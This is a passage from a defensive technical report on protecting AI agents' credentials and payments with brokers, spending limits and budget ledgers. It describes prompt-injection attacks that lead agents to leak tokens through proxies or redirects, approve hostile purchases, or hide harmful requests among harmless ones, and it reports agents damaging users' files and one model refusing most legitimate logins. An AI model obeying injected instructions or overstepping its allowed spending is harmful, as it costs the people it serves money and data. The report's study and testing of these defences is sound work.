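Even the right person may stop reading requests and approve them out of habit after seeing too many harmless ones. An attacker can exploit this approval fatigue by hiding one harmful request among many ordinary ones. Hartman suggests limiting how many requests an agent can make, forcing a pause after several approvals in a row, and flagging unusual patterns. The broker could also occasionally present a harmless request as suspicious to check whether the approver is paying attention, although each test adds another prompt. Hartman offers no evidence that these measures work and concedes that technical controls cannot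 fully solve the problem.

### How carefully people review requests

There is little measured evidence on this. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides the most direct evidence, from an experiment in which 113 people who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven went beyond the tasks, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

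People who had to approve every action still allowed 96 of 238 unwanted ones, or 40%. They spent about eight seconds on each decision. The unwanted action they approved most often was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people might reasonably welcome. Excluding that call, they still allowed 32%. Twelve of 34 people approved a permanent deletion.

Another group saw only the requests that an automated reviewer had flagged. The reviewer flagged all seven unwanted actions, but people approved them 46% of the time. A third group wrote its own rules in advance to allow each kind of action, forbid it, or have the agent ask first. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules and approved 67% of the unwanted actions the agent asked about.

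Both groups saw far fewer prompts than the first, yet neither was more careful, so reducing the number of prompts may not be enough. But the experiment could not test fatigue over weeks of use, and nobody risked losing real files or money. An engineer who knows the company's servers might do better, or might approve faster because the requests look familiar.

Evidence about software professionals is mostly self-reported. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 and surveyed 115. Participants said they looked more closely at risky actions and important tasks, and that trust in the agent and time pressure also affected how much they checked. The researchers warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so software should not treat them as a lasting preference.

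*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt lacked the information the user needed to make a decision. Some reports involved both problems. For example, a user who sees only `python3 setup.py` in a prompt can't tell what the script will do. Because these are all reports of failures, they can't be used to estimate how often reviewers catch a mistake.

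The same criticism could apply to the server deletion. A phone that displays `DELETE i-0a41` meets SUDP's requirement for an accurate display, but few employees would recognise the identifier. The company's prompt should also show the server's current name, who created it, when anyone last used it and whether a backup exists. The broker should get these facts from the cloud provider, because a manipulated agent could describe a customer's server as an abandoned test machine.

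## Testing whether the secret stays out of reach

One wrong setting can make even a well-designed broker leak the GitHub token, so the company should test its own installation before the agent handles real bug reports, and again after every update.

The company needs a positive control, a test that succeeds only if the broker has a working token and uses it. Negative controls, such as searching the agent's machine, then check that the token does not appear anywhere outside the broker. These checks are not enough on their own, because the search would also find nothing if the broker were switched off or had no token, and a sandbox without a network connection would pass every test for leaks.

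### A test procedure

The company needs two test secrets. One is a real GitHub token that can read a single private repository containing nothing important. The other is a made-up string that the broker attaches to requests going to a small web server the company runs. That server records each request in full, so the company can see what the broker sent. A second recording server, at a different address, stands in for an attacker's site.

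1. From the agent's machine, request a file in the private repository through the broker, without supplying a credential. GitHub should return the file.
2. Remove the token from the broker and repeat the request. It should fail. If it still works, the agent has access from somewhere else. Put the token back before continuing.
3. Search the agent's environment variables, files, conversation history and logs for both secrets, including in common encodings such as Base64. Print a request as the agent's program prepares it, to check that it has no authorisation header. Then plant a third made-up secret in a file and a variable, and make sure the search finds both copies.
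4. Send a request through the broker to the second recording server. It should arrive without either secret. If the firewall blocks it, allow that address during the test, because a request that never arrives can't show what the broker would have attached.
5. Try near misses, such as an unencrypted request to the right host, a redirect from the first recording server to the second, and a request that names the second server as its proxy.
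6. Have the first recording server repeat the secret in its reply. The agent should receive the reply with the secret removed.
7. Try to reach GitHub, the store of secrets and the cloud provider's metadata address without using the broker. Programs on a cloud server can often get temporary credentials from the metadata address. All three attempts should fail.

A recording server is better evidence of what an agent sent than the agent's own account. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) measured leaks this way to test whether agents type passwords into phishing sites. Its results also show why step 5 includes an unencrypted request. Claude Opus 4.8 gave away information in 9.4% of cases with a misspelled address, but in 90.6% of cases with the right address and an unencrypted connection. A broker that compares only host names would also send the secret over an unencrypted connection.

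### Corvic's tests of its own vault

Kenney and colleagues ran a smaller test of this kind on their own company's product, Corvic Security Vault, on 27 September 2026. They ran code in its sandbox with one connector at a time, first for FRED, an economic data service, and then for GitHub. Across the two experiments, they made 16 probes in seven areas, with one to five probes in each. They wrote down the expected result of every probe beforehand, and all 16 results matched.

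As a positive control, code in the sandbox requested the details of the logged-in GitHub user without supplying a credential, and GitHub returned them. In the negative controls, no secret appeared in the sandbox's 20 environment variables, in 12 common locations for credential files or in the headers the code could see. Three public services that echo requests showed no GitHub or FRED credential. OpenAI's API rejected a request from the sandbox because it had no login, so the vault had not attached the GitHub token to that request. Requests to two cloud metadata addresses timed out.

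The FRED connector leaked nothing, but it also could not get data for the agent. Its settings put the key in a header, while FRED expects it in the web address, so FRED replied that the key was missing. Correcting the setting would put the key in web addresses, so the logs would then need checking too.

This failure weakens the results of the file and metadata checks. Kenney and colleagues list those checks only under the FRED experiment, where no successful call proved that the vault had a usable key. The problem is probably small, since both experiments used the same kind of sandbox, but the company should run every negative control with a working connector.

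The search could also have missed a key in an unfamiliar format, because it looked only for the prefixes of common tokens and for suspicious variable names. Searching for the exact value of a test secret avoids this problem.

### Redirects, proxies and other untested routes

Kenney and colleagues did not test redirects, OAuth token renewal, MCP sessions, browser tools or many requests at once. They also did not test what happens if an attacker takes over the service meant to receive the secret, or uses DNS rebinding to change the IP address behind a domain name after the broker has checked it. They did not verify how the vault encrypts its secrets, separates customers or keeps its logs.

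Tests should cover redirects, which have already exposed secrets in real products. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-32913* (2026), versions of the agent product OpenClaw before 2026.3.7 forwarded headers such as `X-Api-Key` when one site redirected a request to another. OpenClaw's connections to MCP servers had the same kind of flaw until version 2026.5.12, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-53840* (2026). Testing only ordinary web requests after the first fix would have missed the second flaw, so a company should repeat the redirect test for every route its broker uses to make calls.

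A proxy can also receive a secret intended for another site. OSV's *CVE-2026-18394* (2026) describes a flaw in Strands Agents Tools, a package of ready-made tools for agents. Before version 0.8.2, an attacker could obtain the stored credential by influencing the model to send a web request through the attacker's proxy. Checking only the destination would not stop such a request, because it can still name the right site.

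### CapSeal's results

Jin and colleagues compared their CapSeal broker with two systems that gave the agent the secret directly. They used fixed prompts and scripts in three kinds of test: a legitimate request, an attempt to reveal the secret and an attempt to use it for something forbidden. They ran each kind with a web API key and with an SSH key.

| Test | Two systems without a broker | CapSeal |
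|---|---|---|
| Web API key leaks | 100% | 0% |
| SSH key leaks | 0% | 0% |
| Forbidden use succeeds, web or SSH | 0% | 0% |
| Legitimate request succeeds, web or SSH | 100% | 100% |

Only the first row shows a benefit from the broker. The web key leaked in every trial without CapSeal and in none with it. Because scripts drove the trials, the 100% leak rate does not estimate how often a real model would leak its key. The trials do show that the attack could reach the key only when CapSeal was absent.

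The SSH leakage test is as uninformative as the test of forbidden use, because the systems without a broker also scored zero. The reported 95% confidence interval for forbidden use runs from 0 to 3.7% for every system, which corresponds to about 100 trials each. More trials of the same attempts would not help, because an attack that fails even without a broker can't show whether the defence works. Jin and colleagues needed to find a forbidden request that succeeded with the raw key, then send the same request through CapSeal.

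The CapSeal speed test is more useful. It measured 500 calls per system and protocol to servers on the same machine. The median web call took 0.160 milliseconds directly and 0.309 milliseconds through CapSeal, an added delay of about 0.15 milliseconds. For SSH commands, the broker added 0.21 milliseconds to a median of 7.47, excluding login time. The measurements did not involve a language model. A broker on a separate machine would also add network delay.

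### Which risks barely change

Kenney and colleagues' before-and-after scores cover eight threats. Each score is a likelihood rating multiplied by an impact rating, both from 1 to 5. The scores are expert judgements, not results of the experiments.

| Threat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Connection with too much authority | 20 | 15 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Reuse of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
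| Leaks through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
| Wrongly configured connector | 9 | 6 |
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Secret sent to the wrong site | 20 | 4 |
| Secret found on the agent's machine | 20 | 4 |

The vault most reduces threats in which somebody obtains the secret from the agent. It barely changes excess authority, because it does not narrow what a token permits.

Some of the other scores are harder to accept. Wrong configuration has the lowest starting score, yet one of the two connectors in the experiments was wrongly configured. Two connectors are too few to estimate a rate, but this result gives little reason to think the problem is rare. The score for prompt injection falls by about half, although none of the 16 probes involved injected text. Kenney and colleagues say the most valuable next step would be to run an established prompt-injection benchmark against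 an agent that uses a vault.

### Prompt-injection benchmarks

No published test appears to have done this while also checking whether an API key leaked. The two closest tests both use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does tasks such as paying bills or handling email while reading text that contains attackers' instructions.

The AgentDojo test in *aiAuthZ* provides almost no evidence about the credential broker in the paper's gateway. The test covered 20 combinations of a banking task and an attack, with two models, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash. No attack succeeded with or without the gateway. The gateway did block seven calls that would have served the attacker, including payments and password changes, but it did so using a list of approved payees, and any system with the same list would have blocked the same calls. The list also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee,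 which reduced the share of tasks completed in runs without an attack from 100% to 80%.

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) has a more useful baseline because it tested GPT-4o mini, an old model on which many injections succeed. The agent sees a reference number and a short summary in place of a sensitive document. A separate program makes any call that changes something, after checking that the request matches an approval. Attacks succeeded in 31.5% of 629 AgentDojo cases without protection and in four cases (0.64%) with it. The policy allowed the harmful action in all four. With protection, the agent completed 61% of ordinary tasks, down from 70%.

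Ma and Schmid then removed each protection separately in a small test of 24 attacks. Private information leaked into messages between agents in about 21% of cases when the agent could see the original data, and in none when it saw only references, even without the check on actions. This supports treating extraction and misuse as separate problems. But the protected data were records such as invoices and customer details, so the experiment does not measure how well a broker protects an API key.

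### Measuring a brokered agent

A proper test would give the same agent the same tasks and attacks under three conditions, with the key in its environment, with the broker's policy switched off, and with the broker's policy switched on. Without the runs where the policy is off, nobody could tell whether an attack failed because the agent had no key or because the policy forbade the request.

Newer models resist so many injections that every attack in a test may fail even when the agent is unprotected. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) avoids most of this problem by inserting the attacker's call directly into the agent's run after its first legitimate call, which tests what the surrounding software would allow if the model obeyed. Across 609 combinations from AgentDojo, attacks that send out data or money succeeded 75% to 100% of the time without Muruaga's authorisation system, depending on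 the type of task, and never with it. One attack, removing a user from a chat service, failed even without protection, and Muruaga marks that result instead of counting it as a success for the system.

Inserted calls show what an attacker could do with control of the agent, but not how often an attacker would gain that control. The company should therefore also run the attacks against the live model, and measure three things in both kinds of run:

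- Extraction: whether a test secret reaches an unauthorised server, or appears in the conversation, a log or a public comment.
- Misuse: whether the attacker's action actually happens, judged from the state of the test repository or cloud account.
- Useful work: how many legitimate tasks the agent completes, with and without an attack.

The third measure matters because an agent can avoid leaking secrets by doing nothing. When Ahmed and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to sort an inbox, it gave information to phishing sites in only 1.8% of cases, but it failed to submit anything in 88.3% of the legitimate ones. After a phishing message, none of the seven models they tested found the real site and logged in safely in more than 27.7% of cases. A broker could fail similarly by refusing so many requests that employees start giving the agent keys directly.

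When an attack fails in every trial, the number of trials determines how high its true success rate could still be. For *n* independent trials, the upper limit at 95% confidence is the *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly 3/*n*. This limit is about 14% after 20 trials and falls to 1% after about 300. The trials have to differ, because sending the same forbidden request 300 times to a broker with fixed rules tests only one request.

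## Setting spending limits on cards and wallets

The broker lets the company's agent fix bugs without holding the GitHub token. Keeping card details from the agent when it buys software is harder, because a shop's checkout page usually asks for a card number, expiry date and security code, and the agent may have to enter them itself. Even if the broker filled in the form, the shop would still receive the details. That is riskier than sending GitHub a token it issued, because the shop may be a stranger or belong to the attacker who sells the worthless $480 library.

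A company should give its agent a payment credential that is worth little if stolen, rather than an ordinary company card, which works at almost any shop for years. It should set spending limits with the card issuer or wallet provider. An injected instruction cannot change those limits unless the agent has permission to do so.

### Cards and tokens worth little to a thief

Stripe, a payments company, lets businesses create cards for their agents through its Issuing service. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* lists three credentials an agent can use: the details of a single-use card, a token for one seller, and a token from Visa or Mastercard.

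A single-use card is a card number that stops working after one payment. If the agent buys a $300 licence with one, Stripe approves the payment, cancels the card and declines any later request. A thief who then finds the number in the agent's conversation will normally get nothing, but one who finds it before the purchase can still use it. The broker should therefore create the card just before the agent needs it and set its spending limit to the expected price.

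Shops often test a card with a charge of $1 or less that they never collect. According to Stripe's *Issuing lifecycle controls*, such a test does not use up a single-use card, but the card allows only one test.

Single-use cards work poorly for subscriptions because Stripe would decline the first renewal. The company could give each subscription its own card, with a limit equal to the subscription price. When it no longer wants the tool, it should cancel the card rather than let it expire, because Stripe permits recurring charges on expired cards.

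A Shared Payment Token works with only one seller. It refers to a stored card or other payment method without revealing the number, and it has a maximum amount and can have an expiry time. The buyer's side can revoke it at any time, according to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*. The sample request in Stripe's *Create a SharedPaymentIssuedToken* creates a token worth up to $10 for 24 hours. A thief who copied it could not spend it at another shop. But the seller has to support these tokens, so the agent will still need a card for many websites.

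American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce* quotes a Stripe manager who describes Visa and Mastercard tokens as limited to the customer's intent but usable at any seller that accepts agents' payments. A thief could therefore do more with one of these than with a token for a single seller, depending on its limits.

In Stripe's instructions, "the agent" (the application that handles the purchase) chooses the seller and the amount. If that application lets the model choose them, an attacker who controls the model can have it create a valid token for the attacker's shop. The broker should therefore create the token itself, after checking the order against the company's policy. Stripe also offers tools that let an agent create new cards and cardholders, and the shopping agent should not have them.

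Another option is to require a person's approval each time. In *Giving agents the ability to pay*, Hill, a product manager at Stripe, describes a wallet from which an agent can request a single-use card or a Shared Payment Token. At launch, the wallet's owner had to approve every request before the agent received anything. This could stop the $480 purchase if the owner looked into the shop before approving the request.

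### A card payment from authorisation to settlement

A card payment happens in two stages. The shop first asks whether the card can pay, which is authorisation, and later collects the money, which is capture. With a Stripe card, the steps are as follows:

1. The agent enters the card details. The shop sends an authorisation request through the card network, such as Visa, to Stripe.
2. Stripe checks that the card is active, that the account has enough money and that the company's spending controls allow the purchase.
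3. If the company runs a server that makes its own decisions, Stripe sends it the amount and the merchant's details and waits up to two seconds for an answer.
4. If the answer is yes, Stripe holds the money and the shop completes the order.
5. The shop captures the payment, normally within 24 hours. Hotels, airlines and car rental companies can take up to 31 days. Stripe then releases the hold and deducts the final amount.

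The company's limits of $500 per purchase and $2,000 a month apply at step 2. The company can also restrict the card to certain countries or merchant categories, such as software shops. According to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, an amount limit for one category does not block the others, so the company has to list the permitted categories separately. A category describes the merchant's business, not the product, so a card restricted to software shops would still work at an attacker's software shop. Stripe can restrict a card to named merchants, but so far only in a private preview.

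By default, a new Stripe card with no limits of its own can spend $500 a day. As Stripe words the rule, this default applies only if the company sets no limits at all, so a company that sets only a $500 limit per purchase seems to lose the daily cap. Its agent could then make one $500 purchase after another, limited only by the money in the account.

A monthly limit can apply to a single card or to the cardholder, the person or business to whom Stripe issues cards. If the agent gets a new single-use card for each purchase, a monthly limit on each card doesn't cap the agent's total spending, because every new card starts at zero. A limit on the cardholder covers all of that cardholder's cards.

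At step 3, the company's server can make checks that go beyond fixed limits. The broker could label each card with the order number and expected shop when it creates the card, and the server could decline payments to any other shop. The server could also decline a payment if the agent has tried to pay unusually often in the past few minutes. Two seconds is too short for a person to review a payment, so any human approval has to come before the agent reaches the checkout.

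According to Stripe's *Issuing authorizations*, if the server does not answer in time, Stripe approves or declines the payment based on a setting the company chose earlier. The company should choose to decline, for the same reason the broker should refuse requests when its policy program is down. If the company has no such server, Stripe approves any payment it has no reason of its own to decline.

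### Charges above the limit

All these controls apply to authorisation, not capture. According to Stripe's *Issuing transactions*, captures for approved authorisations always succeed, and the shop can take more than the company approved. In Stripe's example, a shop gets approval for $75 and takes $92.

Card networks deliberately let some merchants charge more than the authorised amount, to cover tips and other costs that nobody knows in advance. Checkout.com's *Overcapture a payment* lists the permitted margins. Outside the European Economic Area, Visa generally allows merchants to take up to 15% more than the authorised amount when the cardholder initiated the payment, and 20% more in some categories. Mastercard allows 20% at restaurants in the United States, for cards issued there. Airwallex's *Handle Overcaptures* confirms that Airwallex, as the card issuer, must honour such charges if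 they come from an eligible type of merchant and stay within the margin. PayPal's default margin is also 15%, but its *MAX_CAPTURE_AMOUNT_EXCEEDED* notes that European payment rules prohibit charges above the amount the payer authorised.

A $500 software purchase outside Europe could therefore settle at $575 without breaking Visa's rule.

A merchant can also charge a card without asking for authorisation, which is called a force post. Increase, which provides card services to other businesses, notes that the issuer can sometimes dispute such a charge because the merchant should have asked first. Cancelling the card does not prevent force posts. In one of Stripe's examples, a merchant charges $15 to a single-use card and Stripe cancels the card, but a force post then takes another $5. Network rules require Stripe to process the charge, and the cardholder may have to file a dispute.

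Delays and faults leave two other gaps. Stripe can take up to 30 seconds to add a purchase to the running total, so several quick purchases might together exceed a monthly limit. And if Stripe fails to answer the card network in time, the network may approve or decline the payment itself. Stripe tells customers to treat a payment as approved if the network approved it, even if Stripe declined it. Stripe does not hold money for such a payment, but the merchant may still collect the money.

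The company should compare every final charge with the amount it approved, using a few lines of ordinary code. It has 110 days after a charge clears to dispute it. A Shared Payment Token avoids part of the problem because its maximum applies to the amount the seller captures. If the broker sets the maximum at $75, the seller should not be able to capture $92 with that token.

### How much an attacker can spend

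The table shows how much Stripe would authorise if an attacker controlled every purchase the agent made and nobody noticed, assuming that Stripe's running totals are up to date.

| Limits on the agent | Purchases attempted | Amount authorised |
|---|---|---|
| $500 per purchase | Ten of $500 in one day | $5,000 |
| $500 per purchase, $2,000 a month | Ten of $500 in one day | $2,000 |
| The same | Four of $500 on 31 January, four on 1 February | $4,000 |
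| The same, with $500 a day | Four of $500 on 31 January, four on 1 February | $1,000 |

In the first row, all ten purchases succeed because each is within the per-purchase limit. The $2,000 monthly limit stops the fifth purchase. But if that limit resets with the calendar month, an agent can spend $2,000 at the end of one month and another $2,000 at the start of the next.

Stripe's documents differ on how the limit period is measured. *Issuing for agents* refers to limits over a "rolling period", which would count the previous 30 days or so. The more detailed page on spending controls states that date-based intervals start at midnight UTC, and the company should plan for that. An attacker could then spend both months' money within a few minutes around midnight UTC at the end of a month, which is 7 p.m. in New York in winter. The daily limit in the last row reduces the damage but sometimes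 delays a legitimate second purchase until the next day.

More generally, the loss is at most

(1 + *c*) × min(*nT*, *kP*, *B*) + *F*.

Here *n* is the number of payments the attacker can make and *T* is the per-transaction limit. *P* is the period limit and *k* is the number of calendar periods the attack touches. *B* is the money available in the account, including any top-ups during the attack, and *c* is the largest fraction by which a merchant can exceed the authorised amount. *F* is the total of any charges that bypass the issuer's authorisation.

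With ten payments of $500, a monthly limit of $2,000 and an attack that spans two calendar months, *nT* is $5,000 and *kP* is $4,000. If *c* is 15% and there are no force posts, the loss is at most $4,600 when the account holds plenty of money, and at most $2,300 when it holds only $2,000 and nobody tops it up. For a small company, keeping little money in the account is the simplest protection against the calendar reset. This works only if automatic top-ups are off, because otherwise *B* grows as the attacker spends.

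A monthly limit caps the losses in each month but not the total. If the attack goes unnoticed for six calendar months and the company keeps refilling the account, the attacker can get $12,000 in authorised payments alone. The formula also assumes that the running totals are correct, which is difficult to ensure when several purchases happen at once.

### Paying for a single request

Agents also buy things that cost a few cents, such as one search or one page of data. Cards are awkward for such small payments, and opening an account with every provider would give the company more keys to protect. Two newer protocols build payment into the web request.

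Older web standards reserve a reply numbered 402, "Payment Required". In the x402 protocol, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase started, a server sends this reply with payment instructions that a program can follow. The agent's software pays and repeats the request with proof of payment, and the server returns the data. Payment is usually in a stablecoin, a digital token designed to keep a fixed value such as one dollar, so the agent needs a wallet that holds stablecoins.

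The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), written by Stripe and the payments network Tempo, also begins with a 402 reply. The server sends a challenge describing the payment, the agent's software returns a credential that satisfies it, and the server confirms with a receipt. The server can tie the challenge to a fingerprint of the request's body so nobody can use the same payment for a changed request.

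MPP payments on Tempo are either one-time charges, which each pay for a single request, or sessions, which suit agents that make hundreds of requests to the same seller. In a session, the agent's software first locks a deposit in escrow, then signs vouchers against it as the agent uses the service. Each voucher doesn't need a separate network transaction, so vouchers add almost no delay. A $10 deposit covers 500 requests at 2 cents each, and a dishonest seller should be able to take no more than the $10.

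A per-transaction limit of $500 gives almost no protection here. At ten requests a second and 2 cents each, the agent spends $720 an hour and would use up the company's $2,000 in under three hours. A software fault that causes a loop could do this as easily as an attacker. For such payments, the company needs a small total budget. It also needs a maximum price per request, because the seller's server sets the price in its reply.

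*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agents' payments, ranks MPP as the most mature of the protocols it covers. In early 2026, MPP was running on Tempo's live network, while x402 had early users but was not yet a standard. None of the protocols protects against every threat in the survey, and in particular none prevents an attacker from manipulating the model. The survey therefore recommends enforcing spending policy where the payment is signed, separately from the model's reasoning.

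Amazon has since made both protocols available to its cloud customers through a service called AgentCore payments. AWS's *AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) announced the full release on 18 August. The service makes the protocols easier to use, but its release does not show that many sellers accept them, so the company will probably still buy most of its software by card.

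### A budget for a wallet

AgentCore pays from a stablecoin wallet run by Coinbase or by Privy, which Stripe owns. The wallet's owner adds money and separately gives the agent permission to spend it. When a server replies with 402, Amazon's software in the agent calls the payment service to get the payment signed, then repeats the request with the proof. The wallet credentials stay outside the agent, as they would with a broker.

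Every payment belongs to a payment session, which has an expiry time and an optional budget that caps total spending. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available*, the service checks each payment before signing it and rejects any that would exceed the session's budget. The sample in AWS's *Create a payment session* allows $100 over 60 minutes. A session without a budget ends only when it expires.

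An earlier Amazon post, *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*, describes two features of the preview version. If signing fails after the service has deducted the amount from the budget, the service puts the amount back. The role that configures sessions cannot make payments, so a program that can spend money cannot also raise its own limit. The company should use the same separation for its Stripe cards.

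A session budget limits spending in each session but doesn't cap the monthly total. If the company's software opens a $100 session for each bug report and handles 20 reports in a night, the agent could spend $2,000 that night. Someone who can file bug reports could cause more sessions to open. The company should therefore also limit how much money it keeps in the wallet.

AgentCore now supports prices that the seller calculates after use, such as charges based on how much text a model produces. Under x402's "upto" scheme, the agent's side approves a maximum and the seller charges for actual use. The full maximum should count against the budget until the final price arrives, because a dishonest seller could charge all of it.

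Wallet payments avoid the unexpected charges that can follow a card authorisation. A seller should not be able to take 15% more than the amount the wallet signed for, and there is no equivalent of a force post. However, it is harder for the company to get its money back than with a card.

### Getting the money back

| Payment | Can the seller take more than the approved amount? | Ways to recover the money |
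|---|---|---|
| Single-use card | Yes, in some cases | A refund or a card dispute |
| Shared Payment Token backed by a card | Not above the token's maximum | A refund or a card dispute |
| One-time stablecoin payment | Not above the signed amount or ceiling | A refund, if the seller agrees |
| Stablecoin session | Not above the deposit | The unused deposit; otherwise a refund, if the seller agrees |

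A card's issuer and network can take money back from a merchant. Generally, nobody can do this with a completed stablecoin payment, so an attacker who receives one can keep it. Whether a payment can be reversed depends on the payment method, not the protocol. For example, Stripe lets an agent make an MPP payment with a card-backed token, which should give the paying company the card's protections.

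Escrow can replace some of what a card network does. Mao and colleagues describe a system for trade between agents that holds both the payment and the goods. It releases them only after another agent judges whether the goods meet the agreement. This helps when a seller delivers nothing, but the seller might bribe the judging agent or secretly run it.

A refund can still arrive after Stripe has cancelled a single-use card, but Stripe cannot always match it to the original purchase and may link it to an unrelated one. Software that automatically adds every refund back to the agent's budget could therefore credit the wrong order. The company should keep refunds out of the budget until someone has matched them to the right purchases.

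### Who pays for the agent's mistake

US law limits what a customer loses through unauthorised payments, with different rules for credit and debit cards. Under Regulation Z, a credit card holder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use. This limit also covers business credit cards, but an issuer that provides ten or more cards for a company's employees can agree different terms with the company.

Regulation E covers debit card transactions and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. A customer whose card is lost or stolen is liable for at most $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of finding out, and at most $500 if they tell it later. If they don't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it, they may have to bear all later losses that a report would have prevented.

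The example company may have neither protection. Its Stripe card draws on money already in an account, so the card is probably not a credit card under Regulation Z, and Regulation E does not cover business accounts. The company would then depend on its contract with Stripe and the card network's dispute rules, and should read both before it gives the agent a card.

Even where the rules apply, they protect only against unauthorised payments. Under Regulation Z, use of a card is unauthorised if the person using it has no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder gets no benefit from the use. Under Regulation E, if a customer gives someone their card or login, payments that person makes with it generally count as authorised until the customer tells the bank otherwise.

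The difference between extraction and misuse therefore has legal consequences. If a thief copies a card number from the agent's log and buys a television, that looks like ordinary card fraud. If an attacker uses a bug report to trick the agent into buying the $480 library, the bank can argue that the customer gave the agent the card to buy software. The customer can reply that nobody authorised the agent to follow a stranger's instructions. Both arguments are reasonable, and the rules were written with people in mind, not programs. A plain mistake, such as buying 50 licences instead of 5, is probably even harder to call unauthorised. The customer might do better to ask the shop for a refund, or to dispute the worthless library as not matching its description.

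American banks treated this as an open question in autumn 2026. The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026) reports that Citi does not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions, but lets some approved services read account information. JPMorgan Chase announced that it would also block outside agents. Bank of America is limiting them while it works out who is liable for the payments they authorise, and wants a person to approve money leaving an account. Officials believe the law may need clarifying.

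Digital Trends' *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money* quotes Rick Wurster, chief executive of the brokerage Charles Schwab, giving a similar reason for blocking agents that use clients' passwords: "something could go wrong and who's liable?" A banking source quoted in Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* cautioned that an agent's activity is not automatically unauthorised if the customer willingly shared the login. There were no confirmed reports of customers losing money this way.

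Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. An economist at the investment firm Apollo calculated that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo would spend $47 billion more a year if they had to pay 3% interest on deposits that now earn nothing, according to The Paypers. Agents that move idle cash to accounts that pay more would pressure banks to pay interest on those deposits. The banks' restrictions apply to logging in to bank accounts, so they should not prevent the example company's agent from paying with a card.

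Shops are divided over whether to allow AI agents. Amazon blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse, in September. A month later, Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) announced a way for agents to buy from Walmart. Customers can give each agent a separate profile, which keeps its purchases apart from the customer's own. Muse began buying through this system in late November, in an invitation-only beta test, according to etailment's *Walmart* (2026). The agent uses a card already stored in the customer's account but cannot see the card number or add another card, and the usual return rights apply. Outside this system, Walmart requires a person to approve every purchase an agent makes.

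Walmart's design solves the checkout problem because the shop already has the customer's card, so the agent never needs to enter it. However, it protects only purchases at Walmart. The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* reports that customers can require approval for every purchase or let the agent spend up to a chosen limit, such as $50, $100 or $200. Press accounts don't make clear whether that limit applies to each order or to all orders combined. If it applies to each order, an agent with a $100 limit could spend $1,000 by placing ten orders.

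## Keeping a shared budget correct

A correctly set spending limit can still fail when agents share it. Suppose the company adds a second agent, and both buy data from a shared budget of $100. Each checks the budget, sees $100 left and spends $80. Each purchase is within the limit, but together they cost $160.

The total was correct when each agent read it, but both read it before either purchase had changed it. A single agent can cause the same problem by sending two requests at once.

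*Global Coherence* (2026) proves that agents that each check only their own spending cannot protect a budget they share. It describes two solutions. The company can split the budget into separate quotas that add up to $100, or keep one ledger and check the total whenever an agent spends. Quotas need less coordination, but one agent cannot use what another has left over. With $50 each, neither could make an $80 purchase. A ledger avoids this problem, and the broker is a natural place to keep it because the broker is outside the agents' control.

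### Reserve, call, settle

The ledger divides the budget into three amounts: settled (already spent), reserved (set aside for calls in progress) and free. They must always satisfy

settled + reserved + free = cap.

For each call or payment, the broker does the following:

1. It works out *q*, the most that the call could cost.
2. In a single database transaction, it checks that the free amount is at least *q* and moves *q* from free to reserved. If there is too little, it refuses the call. No other request can change the ledger between the check and the move.
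3. It records that it is about to make the call, then makes it.
4. When it learns the true cost, *c*, it moves *c* from reserved to settled and returns the rest, *q* − *c*, to free.
5. If it can establish that the call never started, it returns all of *q*. If it cannot tell, *q* stays reserved.

Here is the $100 budget again, with agents A and B:

| Event | Settled | Reserved | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
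| Start | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| A asks for $80, and the broker reserves it | $0 | $80 | $20 |
| B asks for $80, and the broker refuses | $0 | $80 | $20 |
| A's purchase turns out to cost $72 | $72 | $0 | $28 |
| B asks for $25, and the broker reserves it | $72 | $25 | $3 |

Checking the balance without reserving money is not enough to prevent overspending. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes software for running agents, distinguishes a preliminary check from a reservation. The check can reject a call that is too expensive, but it reserves no money, so two agents can both pass it when the budget covers only one of their calls.

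The value of *q* must be a true maximum. If a shop may take 15% more than the authorised price, the broker should reserve $92 for an $80 card payment.

### When nobody knows whether a payment happened

If A's payment request times out, treating it as a failure and returning the money to the budget can cause an overspend.

Zhu and Wang's *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes a budget for two payments, one each for workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request but gets no reply, so the software refunds A's share, and B spends it. Then A's original payment goes through, which makes three payments on a budget for two.

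A longer timeout does not solve this, because a lost request and a slow one look the same to the sender. Zhu and Wang therefore keep the money reserved until the recipient either confirms the payment or proves that it did not accept the request and never will. If neither happens, the system can write the money off, but it can't spend it again. Their ledger tracks six amounts, including separate ones for money in transit between agents, payments with an unknown outcome and money written off. A small company could keep the simpler three-part ledger by counting uncertain payments as reserved and written-off ones as settled.

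This caution may leave some of the budget unused for a long time. An employee can often free it the next morning by checking the seller's order page.

### A request number that stops double payment

An agent that gets no reply to a payment request may try again and pay twice. The standard remedy is an idempotency key, a unique number that the sender attaches to the request and repeats on every retry. If the service receives the same number again, it returns the original result instead of taking another payment.

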